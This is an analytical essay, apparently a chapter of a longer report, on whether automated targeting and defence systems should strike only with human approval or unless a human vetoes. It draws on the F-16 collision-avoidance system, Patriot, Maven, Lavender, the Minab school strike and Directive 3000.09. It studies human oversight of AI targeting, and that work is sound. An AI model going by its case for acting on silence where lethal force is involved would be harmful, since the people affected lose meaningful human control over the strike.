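The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system provides the strongest case for letting a system act unless someone stops it. It continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot, who can override it at any point. The system waits until almost the last moment when recovery is possible, so pilots flying low on purpose seldom trigger it.

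The US Air Force began using the system on its F-16s in 2014, and by about 2020 credited it with saving roughly ten pilots. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft went into a steep dive. The system pulled it out while the instructor was calling over the radio for the student to recover. A system that waited for the pilot's approval would have failed, because the student could not have given it.

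A full assessment would need to count unwanted activations as well as saves. But the system could activate unnecessarily many times and still do more good than harm. Ten lives saved would outweigh a thousand unwanted pull-ups unless more than one in a hundred of those pull-ups killed somebody. A greater danger is that frequent interruptions would lead pilots to switch the system off. Its designers therefore put avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way ahead of preventing collisions.

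The system differs from a timed veto in that it starts a pull-up without waiting for the pilot's answer. Symbols on the pilot's display give a brief warning, but the override is mainly for stopping a pull-up that has already begun. The pilot can use it this way because a pull-up takes several seconds and does no lasting damage if it stops halfway.

### When acting on silence is safe

Acting on silence suits the F-16 because a silent pilot often cannot act, the manoeuvre protects that same pilot, and a needless manoeuvre usually wastes only a few seconds. The information is also unusually reliable, since mountains do not move and no one is trying to disguise them. The table applies these conditions to air defence and to a strike on the truck from the earlier example.

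| | F-16 about to hit the ground | Missile approaching a base | Truck parked beside a warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely reason for silence | Pilot unconscious, disoriented or distracted | Too little time, or trust in the system | Reviewer busy, unsure or absent |
| Harm if the system is wrong | Brief interruption | Possible loss of a friendly aircraft | Deaths of people near the truck |
| Chance to reverse the action | Throughout the manoeuvre | A few seconds | Little or none |
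| Harm from waiting | Almost certain crash | Possible hit within a minute | The truck may leave, but may be found again |
| Quality of the evidence | Known position and fixed terrain | Depends on how many friendly aircraft are nearby | Often ambiguous, and an enemy may disguise a target |

The first three rows and the last matter less when waiting is almost certain to be fatal. Let L be the loss that action would prevent if the alert is correct, and c the harm it would do if the alert is false. Acting on silence has the better expected result when the chance that the alert is correct is greater than c / (c + L), which is the earlier model's break-even ratio written as a probability. If a needless pull-up does a thousandth of the harm of a crash, the system should act once the chance of a crash exceeds about 0.1%. If a wrong strike does nine times as much harm as a valid one does good, acting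 on silence has the better expected result only when the nomination is more than 90% likely to be valid.

Air defence falls between the two, and how well it meets the conditions depends on where the system is used. Systems that protect tanks intercept rockets within milliseconds, which leaves no time for a decision, so the only alternative to automatic fire is no defence. ARI exempts these systems from the five-second minimum review time it proposes for other weapons. A ship in open water with no aircraft nearby also meets the conditions fairly well, since almost anything that approaches at a missile's speed will be a missile, but a Patriot battery under a busy air route meets them poorly.

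The 2003 figures don't show whether automatic firing was worthwhile, even for Patriot. The nine missiles Patriot stopped might have killed far more people than the three it killed by mistake, so firing was probably better than having no defence. But the alternative was semi-automatic mode, in which crews would have authorised some of those nine interceptions in time. If they had authorised eight, automatic mode would have added one interception and, on Hawley's account, caused the loss of one F/A-18. If they had authorised only three, it would have added six interceptions for the same loss. The Defense Science Board's public summary doesn't give the information needed to tell which case is more likely.

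Requiring consent to fire on aircraft but not on missiles would not have protected the aircrews in either 2003 case, because the software had classified both aircraft as missiles. A default based on target type is only as safe as the classification. Limiting automatic fire by place and time may work better. For example, commanders could allow it while a salvo is under way, or in airspace they have closed to friendly aircraft, and require consent again when the salvo ends.

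Most offensive strikes meet none of the conditions. If a reviewer says nothing about the truck, that is no reason to think the reviewer would have wanted the strike. The people near the truck gain nothing from the strike and cannot override it. Waiting for approval also seldom leads to immediate deaths.

The closest exception is a launcher that is about to fire. If a truck is raising its rockets towards a town, a minute's delay may lead to as many deaths as a delay in missile defence would. But the reviewer still has to judge whether the object on the truck is a launcher or a crane, which is harder than judging whether an F-16 is about to hit a hillside. Urgency makes waiting more harmful, but it doesn't make the nomination more likely to be correct. A commander who wants a veto design for such targets would need separate evidence that the software can recognise a launch in progress, and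 would have to keep the setting from applying to other trucks.

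## Approval of strikes proposed by AI software, and the rules on it

A Patriot crew can set its system to fire unless someone stops it. Published accounts of American and Israeli practice describe a wait-for-approval design for software that nominates targets on the ground. A US defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own and that military leaders control every engagement (Amoussou, 2026, *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*). Critics question the value of this approval more often than whether it takes place.

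### From nomination to strike in Maven

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, grew out of a project that began in 2017 to find possible militant hideouts in drone footage. By March 2026 every US regional command used it, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and the Pentagon was making it a permanent programme with stable funding.

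*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes what the system does. For the truck beside the warehouse, the steps would be as follows.

1. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data in one picture of the battlefield, which includes the truck.
2. The software lists possible targets by type, such as missile batteries, and ranks them by importance.
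3. It finds the friendly unit best placed to strike the truck and proposes a plan, including the direction of attack and the munitions.
4. A commander selects the target and a strike package by clicking on the screen.
5. After the strike, the software reviews the damage reports and can produce a new target list within minutes.

In a wait-for-approval design, the worst result of a commander not responding is a missed strike. But the software has already filled in much of what the commander approves. A commander who carefully checks that a truck is a launcher may still accept the proposed munition without asking whether a smaller one would do, much as clinicians often left a prefilled number of tablets unchanged.

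In late 2024, Maven began using Anthropic's AI model Claude. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that Claude's role is to scan and summarise documents, while Maven as a whole can suggest targets and cut planning time from hours or days to minutes. The Pentagon later barred Anthropic from military work after a dispute over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and turned to other companies, including OpenAI.

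### How many strikes, and how much review

The American air and missile campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The White House later reported more than 13,000 targets hit in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

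On the first day, US forces hit a target every 86 seconds on average. Officers could have spent longer than that judging each target, because many can work at once and can review fixed targets before a war begins. If each review took ten minutes, 1,000 of them would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. The daily totals therefore don't show whether the review was careful or hasty.

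Klare writes that officers "supposedly" reviewed every target before a strike order. Testing this would require knowing how many nominations they received, how many they refused and how many lapsed without an answer. The published totals cover only targets that US forces struck, and they don't show how many strikes were wrong. The White House said every target was a legitimate military target, while the New York Times and other news organisations reported visible destruction of civilian facilities.

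It is unclear how many of the nominations came from AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. US forces also hit roughly 1,000 targets that day. It seems more likely that somebody merged two different figures than that commanders struck nearly everything Claude suggested. According to Albergotti, the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas fixed targets come from lists analysts have compiled over decades. Many of the first day's targets were probably fixed.

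### A possible move towards a veto

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, which it has not published. According to Amoussou's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, a person initiates each action under the existing rules, but the new text describes AI starting some steps while a person supervises. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), an article on a software company's website, quotes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Wondrasek takes this to mean that commanders will be able to veto engagements but may have only seconds to do so.

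The quoted phrase does not show whether the "action" that goes ahead unless a supervisor objects is a strike. It could be sending a drone to photograph the truck again, in which case failing to stop an unnecessary flight would waste some fuel. If the action is launching a missile, the Pentagon has replaced a consent design with a veto design for the most important decision. The defence official's statement to Bloomberg suggests the first reading, but only the text of the doctrine could confirm which is right.

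### Lavender and the 20-second review

Israel's Lavender system marked people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. Israeli intelligence officers told journalists anonymously in 2024 that operators approved each nomination in about 20 seconds, a figure Wondrasek also mentions. The officers said the check was mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

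The Israeli military rejected this account and denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom soldiers could attack. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

The two accounts conflict over what the software did, but only partly over the reviews, because officers can skip an examination that the rules require. The officers' claims are still allegations, and the military's reply describes its rules but doesn't show how well people followed them. Records of what reviewers opened, and for how long, would be better evidence than either account.

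If the officers are right, the approvals added very little. Twenty seconds may be enough to recognise a launcher in a clear photograph, but not to examine the phone records and contacts that led software to label someone a militant. Confirming that the person is a man catches only one kind of error. Suppose 10 of 100 nominations are wrong and one of the 10 is a woman. The check would stop that one and let through the other nine, who might include a man with the same name as a militant. In the earlier model, d would be 0.1. If every nomination were answered, a veto design would lead to the same nine wrong strikes.

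### The school at Minab

On the first day of the Iran campaign, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Airwars, which documents civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, according to its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026). Iranian authorities said at least 175 people died.

The school building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool wasn't linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but nobody updated the database. According to the New York Times, the imagery was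 seven years old.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) summarises the preliminary findings of a US military investigation, which the New York Times reported on 11 March. According to these findings, officers at US Central Command produced the coordinates for the strike from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Five months after the strike, the Pentagon had not accepted responsibility or released its findings.

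The claims about Minab therefore have different standing.

| Claim | Source of the claim | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| A US missile hit the school because of outdated data | The military's preliminary findings, through the press | Reported finding, not officially released |
| An analyst's 2019 note never reached commanders | Los Angeles Times | Press investigation |
| AI was not the cause | Unnamed officials and former officers | Denial, without published records |
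| Over-reliance on AI led to the strike | Critics of the campaign | Allegation |
| The strike broke the laws of war | Human Rights Watch | An advocacy group's legal judgement |

Accounts of AI's role differ. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed "human error in wartime". Albergotti's sources agree, and say the compound would have been on a list of fixed targets that analysts had drawn up in advance. Klare also considers human error the most likely cause, but cites a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated list without adequate supervision. Both accounts could be true if software built the first day's list from the old database. The original error would then be the outdated record, which the software passed on.

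Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since an internet search or a comparison of old and new satellite images could have revealed the school. That depends on what information the AI receives, because a system that read only the official database would have found a naval facility.

It is also uncertain how closely anyone checked the target. Reviewers commonly re-examine each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. US doctrine also includes target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, but commanders can choose whether to use it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the opening strikes of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is not publicly known whether Central Command vetted the school. More than nine years before the war, *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*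 (Aftergood, 2016) reported a warning in the Pentagon's targeting manual that careless target development could have grave strategic consequences.

### What either default would have changed at Minab

No default at the final approval step helps when reviewers respond but cannot see the error. If the usual consent rule applied, somebody approved the strike on the school, and that person or an earlier reviewer responded without objecting. Under a veto design, the same people would presumably have looked at the same outdated record, found nothing wrong and let the countdown run out. If they had been required to choose yes or no, they would have chosen yes.

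An illustrative calculation shows how much more the evidence can matter. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 nominations rest on outdated records, and that reviewers judge 95% of all nominations in time. Suppose also that they object to 5% of the outdated nominations they judge when the screen shows only the old record, and to 60% when it also shows the analyst's note.

| What the reviewer sees | Wrong strikes, consent | Wrong strikes, veto |
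|---|---|---|
| The old record only | 18.1 | 19.1 |
| The old record and the analyst's note | 7.6 | 8.6 |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, showing the note prevents about ten wrong strikes under either design. Switching from approve-unless-vetoed to wait-for-approval prevents one wrong strike and blocks 49 valid ones. The default matters little here because reviewers leave only one nomination in twenty unanswered.

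Minab is still not evidence that the default had no effect on the campaign as a whole. Investigators look into wrong strikes that took place, but they have no reason to look into a wrong nomination that lapsed because nobody got round to approving it. Any wrong strikes that the consent rule prevented would therefore be missing from the record.

Earlier steps in the process also had defaults. The building stayed in the database as a military facility unless somebody changed the entry. This works much like a veto design, except that the analyst's objection went somewhere it had no effect. Vetting happened only if someone asked for it. If entries had expired unless an analyst confirmed them with recent images, somebody would have had to look at the site again. Even this might not have saved the school, since analysts did review it several times, and renewing the entry from old images would have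 been another formality.

Waiting would have done little harm at Minab. A fixed compound that had been in the database for years would still have been there a day later, so there was time to take a new photograph. By contrast, a crew intercepting a missile may have half a minute.

### The categories in Directive 3000.09

The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. They do not explicitly require a human to approve each strike. As CNN reports, the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the process they can use AI.

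The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. It is meant to reduce the risk of failures that lead to unintended attacks, according to the department's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains the directive's three categories.

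| Category | Who selects the target | What a person must be able to do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator, who may select one target or a specific group | Nothing further |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Monitor the attack and halt it |
| Autonomous | The weapon | Nothing further |

A homing missile that an officer aims at a truck is semi-autonomous. Israel's Harpy drone, which circles over an area and dives on any radar whose signal matches one in its library, counts as autonomous.

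A consent design roughly matches the semi-autonomous category, and a veto design roughly matches the operator-supervised one, so changing only the default can move a weapon from one category to the other. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives an example. The company Anduril marketed its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises. But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, the operator still had to decide whether to attack each potential target. That requirement kept the drone in the semi-autonomous category, although its engineering would allow operator-supervised use.

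Even semi-autonomous weapons do not need approval for every strike, because an operator can select a group of targets. The directive's examples of such groups are narrow, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security describes a drone swarm launched at a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the original approval still covers a lone tank that the swarm finds in a nearby wood. If it does, approval to strike the formation also allows the swarm to search the area for targets.

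Weapons in all three categories must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning depends on the weapon and the situation. Britain uses a similar phrase, "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Neither phrase specifies what should happen when a reviewer does not answer.

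The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. So even an autonomous weapon may not strike outside those limits if the operator is silent, but the directive leaves open whether silence permits or blocks a strike within them.

Senior officials must also approve autonomous weapons, once before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for "urgent military need", and must now tell Congress about any waiver. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, though many news reports have said it does.

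The directive exempts certain operator-supervised defences from the senior review. The main exemption covers weapons that protect a crewed base, ship or vehicle from attacks too fast or too numerous for a slower response. These weapons may select only objects, such as incoming missiles, not people. The Phalanx gun fits this description. Exempt weapons must still allow appropriate human judgement. The exemption would not cover a system that chose trucks to attack in enemy territory.

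### The software outside the definition

Maven shows a gap in these rules. The directive applies only to weapons, and Maven only informs the people who use them. The semi-autonomous category covers the missile a commander fires at the truck, but not the software that marked the truck as a launcher, ranked it and chose the missile.

*Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, proposes to close this gap. It would classify software as an autonomous weapon if the software can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether or not it sits inside a munition. That definition would cover a version of Maven that ordered strikes unless somebody objected, but not one that waited for somebody to approve each strike with a click, however little thought went into the click. The proposal would therefore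 make the choice of default legally important, but it does not address the quality of the review.

### The revision that was due in September

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. He also ordered it to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

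The deadline was 3 September. No revised directive appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version is still the one to use. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have revised the directive without publishing it. The law requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days, but this notice does not make the text public.

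CSIS reports that the memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action. A veto design can provide that ability to intervene, and the requirement does not mean that anyone must approve a strike beforehand.

### The Senate's draft

Congress could set the rules in law, which would prevent the Pentagon from revising them on its own. The Senate Armed Services Committee included a framework for AI and autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. Small Wars Journal describes a provision by Senator Mark Kelly that would write Directive 3000.09 into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) attributes most of the committee's wording to a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and substantial parts to Kelly's.

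The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds specific requirements. Systems would have to let a human operator supervise them and intervene or stop them, and they would need fail-safe mechanisms for switching to manual control. They would also have to give the operator adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. A new repository would collect reports of failures and near misses.

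The listed requirements do not include approval of each strike. For conventional weapons, a veto design with a good display and a working stop button could satisfy them. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Its only firm prohibition was on AI deciding to launch or detonate nuclear weapons.

The record-keeping could be the more useful part. Records of why the software chose a target and what the reviewer saw would let investigators determine whether anyone could have noticed an error that was missed.

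### The UN draft and the November conference

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary devices. A group of government experts worked on a draft known as the rolling text, which changed from meeting to meeting. Aurel Sari analyses the June 2026 version in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026).

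The draft covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by the person operating them. Decision-support tools fall outside this definition, and so do weapons that attack a target a human has already chosen. The rules would therefore not apply to Maven if a person had to click to approve each strike. If the same software fired unless someone vetoed the strike, the rules would probably apply, since the attack would need no human intervention.

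The draft calls for human judgement and control appropriate to the circumstances for the weapons it covers. Delegations complained that this was vague. Another paragraph calls for a responsible chain of command, "including ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari points out that this could mean a human must make every legal assessment, or only that a human must answer for how it is made. He defends the second reading because the first would in effect outlaw all weapons that choose their own targets, which is not the draft's aim.

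Sari's reasoning applies to the truck. Deciding that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that a particular vehicle is a launcher and not, in his example, an ice-cream van. The duty to verify applies to the specific object, so nobody can fulfil it until the weapon has found one. At that point, the weapon must return the decision to a person, do part of the verifying itself, or break off whenever it cannot resolve the legal questions. Sari considers returning the decision to a person self-defeating because it slows the weapon down.

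The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, is stricter in one respect, because it holds that people cannot delegate legal determinations to a machine. But it wants users to make those determinations when they activate a weapon, for every strike the weapon might carry out, with tight limits on targets, area and duration. This is closer to approving a carefully restricted list of targets in advance than to approving each attack.

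The expert group adopted a weakened report in September, and the convention's review conference met in Geneva in November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and by the early hours of 21 November the text had also lost a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle whether it will be binding. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) also describes the result among the convention's 128 parties as minimal.

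| Text | Approval of each strike | Ability to intervene | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, semi-autonomous weapons | A person selects the target, but may select a group | Not part of the definition | In force |
| Directive 3000.09, operator-supervised weapons | No | Yes | In force |
| Directive 3000.09, autonomous weapons | No | Not part of the definition | In force |
| Senate committee draft | No | Yes | Committee draft, June 2026 |
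| UN rolling text, June 2026 | No explicit requirement in the paragraphs Sari discusses | Depends on what suits the context | Draft |
| November 2026 mandate | No | No | Agreed, but without content |

### The case for requiring approval

Some people hold that a machine should not decide to kill, however accurate it is. Pope Leo XIV's May 2026 encyclical takes this view and rules out leaving lethal and other irreversible decisions to machines, according to Wondrasek. Anyone who accepts this will reject an approve-unless-vetoed design for strikes, even if it causes fewer wrong strikes, because the machine's decision would stand if nobody objected. A wait-for-approval design hardly meets the standard either if the reviewer approves nominations without reading them.

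A second argument for requiring approval is that it makes a person responsible for every strike. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told Small Wars Journal of a concern that autonomous systems could kill civilians "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain". At Minab, though, the officer who gave the order may have been the last of several people who relied on a bad record, and punishing that officer alone would not correct the database.

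The practical argument for a consent rule is that it would limit the damage from repeated errors. Albergotti observes that automation allows many more strikes, so in the worst case it could "make deadly errors at scale". If a fault marked every truck in a city as a launcher, as in the earlier example, a reviewer who noticed the pattern after ten nominations could refuse the rest without having to veto each one before a countdown ended.

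### The case for leaving the choice to commanders

The US government holds that the right amount of human involvement varies too much for one rule. Air defence supports this, since requiring approval for each interception could let missiles through. But that is a reason to make an exception for defence, which the directive already does, not to leave offensive strikes without a rule.

Jamming is a better argument for offensive discretion. In Ukraine, jamming constantly cuts drones' radio links, and a drone that has lost its link cannot request approval. Under a consent design, it has to let the target go. This does not favour a veto design, however, because the operator cannot send a veto over a broken link either. A commander who wants the drone to strike anyway is choosing full autonomy and should assess it as such.

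Supporters also point to rivals. Ross Coffman, a retired US general, told the news site Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans, and gave the example of a weapon that fires automatically when it detects movement. CSIS warns that Russia is learning from autonomous systems in combat while the United States deliberates. If an enemy acts faster, waiting for approval could mean missing more valid strikes and perhaps losing soldiers. But a weapon that fires at any movement would also hit civilians and its own side, so speed alone doesn't justify copying it.

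Some also claim that machines may identify targets more accurately than people. In a 2018 paper, the US government argued that automated targeting could reduce civilian casualties. Where this is true, it is a reason to let software nominate or check targets. It does not show that nominations should go ahead when nobody answers them, because that depends on how many of the unanswered ones are wrong.

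Finally, approval may give false comfort. In September 2026, witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI supports (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, fears that approving targets could become a "mere formality". If reviewers approve everything, a legal requirement for their approval adds only paperwork and someone to blame. This is a reason to improve the review, since a reviewer who does not examine nominations will not veto the wrong ones either.

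For most offensive strikes, the case for requiring approval seems stronger. Commanders need speed when a launcher is about to fire and autonomy when the enemy is jamming the link, but many targets involve neither. Requiring a "yes" for a building that has been on a list for years is a small burden on the attacker. This requirement would not have been enough, however, to save the children at Minab, whose school had probably been approved as a target in this way.

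## Choosing the default, the time limit and the tests

A commander who requires approval for most offensive strikes must still decide how long reviewers get, what the system does when the radio link drops, and how to test whether reviewers catch mistakes. Hardly any research has tested these choices on strikes. Most of the relevant evidence comes from students, programmers, airport screeners and AI reviewers, so commanders can use it to decide what to try but not to predict error rates in targeting.

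### Setting the default

If a strike goes ahead because nobody vetoed it, nobody may have reviewed it, so the commander needs to know what share of unanswered nominations is invalid. Suppose the commander thinks one wrong strike does as much harm as 20 valid strikes do good. Under the earlier break-even rule, a veto design is then worthwhile only if fewer than one in 21 unanswered nominations (4.8%) is invalid.

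*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, recommends checking about 3/q examples and finding no errors before accepting that a kind of work needs no review, where q is the highest acceptable error rate. If q is 4.8%, investigators must check 63 unanswered nominations and find every one valid. If one is invalid, they need to check about 100 in total to be equally confident. The sample should also cover many days and places, because nominations that rely on the same outdated map may all be wrong.

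The right response also depends on why nobody answered.

| Reason for silence | What a good log would show | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| The link failed | The screen never displayed the nomination | Hold the strike and restore the link |
| The reviewer was busy or absent | Displayed but never opened | Hold it and alert someone else |
| The reviewer was unsure | Opened, no answer | Hold it and look for more evidence |
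| The reviewer agreed but did not say so | Opened, no answer | Add a "no objection" button |

Silence supports the strike only in the last case, and without the extra button no one can tell from the log whether silence meant agreement or doubt. Holding the strike is therefore the better default unless waiting is very dangerous, as in missile defence.

### Setting the review window

A time limit equal to the average decision time is too short. If judgement times follow the earlier exponential pattern with a mean of 20 seconds, only 63% of judgements finish within 20 seconds. The limit would have to be 60 seconds for 95% to finish, and 92 seconds for 99%.

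Records from a system that already has a time limit can mislead designers, because they leave out every judgement that took too long. With a 30-second window, the judgements that finish in time average 11.4 seconds. A designer who took this for the true average would expect 95% of judgements to finish within 34 seconds, when about 82% would. Exercises should therefore let some reviewers finish without a deadline, while giving them as many nominations and interruptions as on a busy day. The clock should start when the nomination appears on the screen, since the drone operators in Mitchell and colleagues' study lost most of their time to problems they had not noticed.

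Time pressure can also change people's answers. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a pathology experiment with 28 participants in which a measure of reliance on AI advice rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it. The change is small, but it suggests that a tight deadline may lower d, the chance of objecting to an invalid target, as well as r, the chance of answering in time.

However, more time does not guarantee better judgement. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer were generally better at resisting wrong AI advice. Participants with more at stake took longer but still tended to defer to the AI when it was wrong, though the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Designers should measure accuracy at several window lengths to find where extra time stops improving it.

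### When the link fails or the queue is full

In a veto design, a strike goes ahead if the veto fails to reach the weapon. The countdown should start only after the reviewer's console confirms that it has displayed the nomination. The console should then send the weapon a regular signal until launch, and the weapon should hold its fire if the signal stops. Without this safeguard, jamming could release every nomination in the queue while reviewers were unable to veto any of them. The drawback is that an enemy can prevent strikes by jamming the link.

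A consent design has a different weakness, which is that an approval delayed by a lost link can arrive after the situation has changed. An officer might approve a strike on a truck at noon, but the message might not reach the drone until 12:10, after a family has gathered around the truck. Each approval should therefore carry an expiry time, after which the drone should discard it.

When several nominations arrive together, the system can start each countdown only after the reviewer has finished with the previous nomination. In the earlier example, four nominations arrived at once with 30 seconds each, and the reviewer had only a 7% chance of judging the fourth in time. With one countdown at a time, the reviewer has a 78% chance of judging each one in time. Reviewing all four can then take up to two minutes, and some targets may leave. The system should never switch from consent to veto because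 the queue is long, since that would remove the approval requirement when reviewers have the least time to object.

*Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, suggests that organisations prepare a manual or partly manual fallback for when an automated service fails, and agree how long they will use it. The guidance concerns decisions about people's data, but a targeting cell could similarly decide in advance who will review nominations when the software is down, and how many those reviewers can handle.

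### Designs between consent and veto

Some designs change what happens when a reviewer doesn't respond, while others try to improve the reviewers' answers. The table compares several designs for the original 100 nominations, 10 of them invalid, on the assumption that a second reviewer is as good as the first, makes independent mistakes and sees the target before it leaves.

| Design | Valid strikes | Wrong strikes |
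|---|---|---|
| Consent | 68.4 | 3.2 |
| Veto | 86.4 | 5.2 |
| Silence holds the strike and alerts a second reviewer | 82.1 | 3.8 |
| Forced choice, if targets stay put | 85.5 | 4.0 |
| Two people must approve every strike | 52.0 | 1.0 |

Alerting a second reviewer when the first doesn't respond recovers about three-quarters of the valid strikes that a wait-for-approval design misses because of silence. It adds less than a third of the wrong strikes that an approve-unless-vetoed design would add. It requires more staff and takes up to one more review window. It also works less well when both reviewers are silent for the same reason, such as a blurred image or a jammed link.

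A related proposal in The Cove would require a second officer to approve AI-recommended strikes above a set threshold, for example where the expected harm to civilians is high. Each unit would specify the officer's rank and the longest acceptable delay. The last row of the table shows that requiring two approvals for every strike would prevent many valid ones, which is a good reason to reserve the requirement for the most dangerous cases.

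**Different defaults for different targets.** A commander could let interceptors launch at incoming rockets unless someone vetoes them, but require approval for strikes on trucks. This avoids delay where it is most dangerous but, as with Patriot, relies on correct classification, which can depend on the conditions. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the Maven software correctly identified tanks 60% of the time in early tests, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Today's software may be much better, but a default that is safe in clear weather could still be dangerous in a snowstorm. To avoid confusion, the screen should show what will happen to each nomination if nobody responds.

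Forcing reviewers to choose "yes" or "no" holds up the queue and may push those in doubt to guess. The screen should therefore also offer "cannot tell" and send cases marked that way to someone else.

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested the effect of requiring people to give a reason when they accept or reject an AI suggestion. In the study, 129 students received eight AI suggestions for improving a research proposal. Four were sound and four were flawed, for instance because they cited invented references. The researchers randomly assigned some students to explain each decision in writing and others only to accept or reject.

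Students who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% in the other group. They did not accept fewer of the sound ones. But the median decision time rose from about two minutes to five among students who did not accept everything. Many reasons were superficial, such as "worth adding", and some students rejected every flawed suggestion with the same few words.

Slower decisions would matter more in a targeting queue than in a classroom. Suppose strike reviewers made the same errors as these students, and giving reasons raised their average decision time from 20 to 40 seconds. Under a consent design with a 60-second window, wrong strikes per hundred nominations would fall from 6.2 to 3.2, and valid strikes from 69 to 60. Reviewers should have to give reasons for approvals as well as refusals, so that approving is not the easier choice.

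**Identifying the target independently.** The reviewer could first see the video without the software's label and choose from a list such as "launcher", "crane", "cargo truck" and "cannot tell". The software's label would then appear, and any disagreement would put the strike on hold. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested a similar arrangement, in which people decided before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their decision. It also tested delaying the suggestion by 30 seconds and showing it only on request. The 2021 paper found that such measures can reduce overreliance on AI, but that the most effective ones were often the most frustrating, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

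Deciding before seeing the AI's advice also takes time. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports an experiment in which people under time pressure answered faster and with similar accuracy when they saw the AI's advice first. Independent identification therefore suits a parked truck better than an approaching missile. Identifying a target independently also requires independent evidence, which the outdated record at Minab could not have provided. The Cove's proposals include a script in which a legal officer asks whether evidence separate from the AI's shows that the target is lawful.

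With advance consent, a commander approves strikes on a certain kind of target within a set area and period. The weapon then needs no communications link that could be jammed, but the commander is approving strikes on objects that nobody has seen yet and, as Sari (2026) points out, cannot fully verify them in advance.

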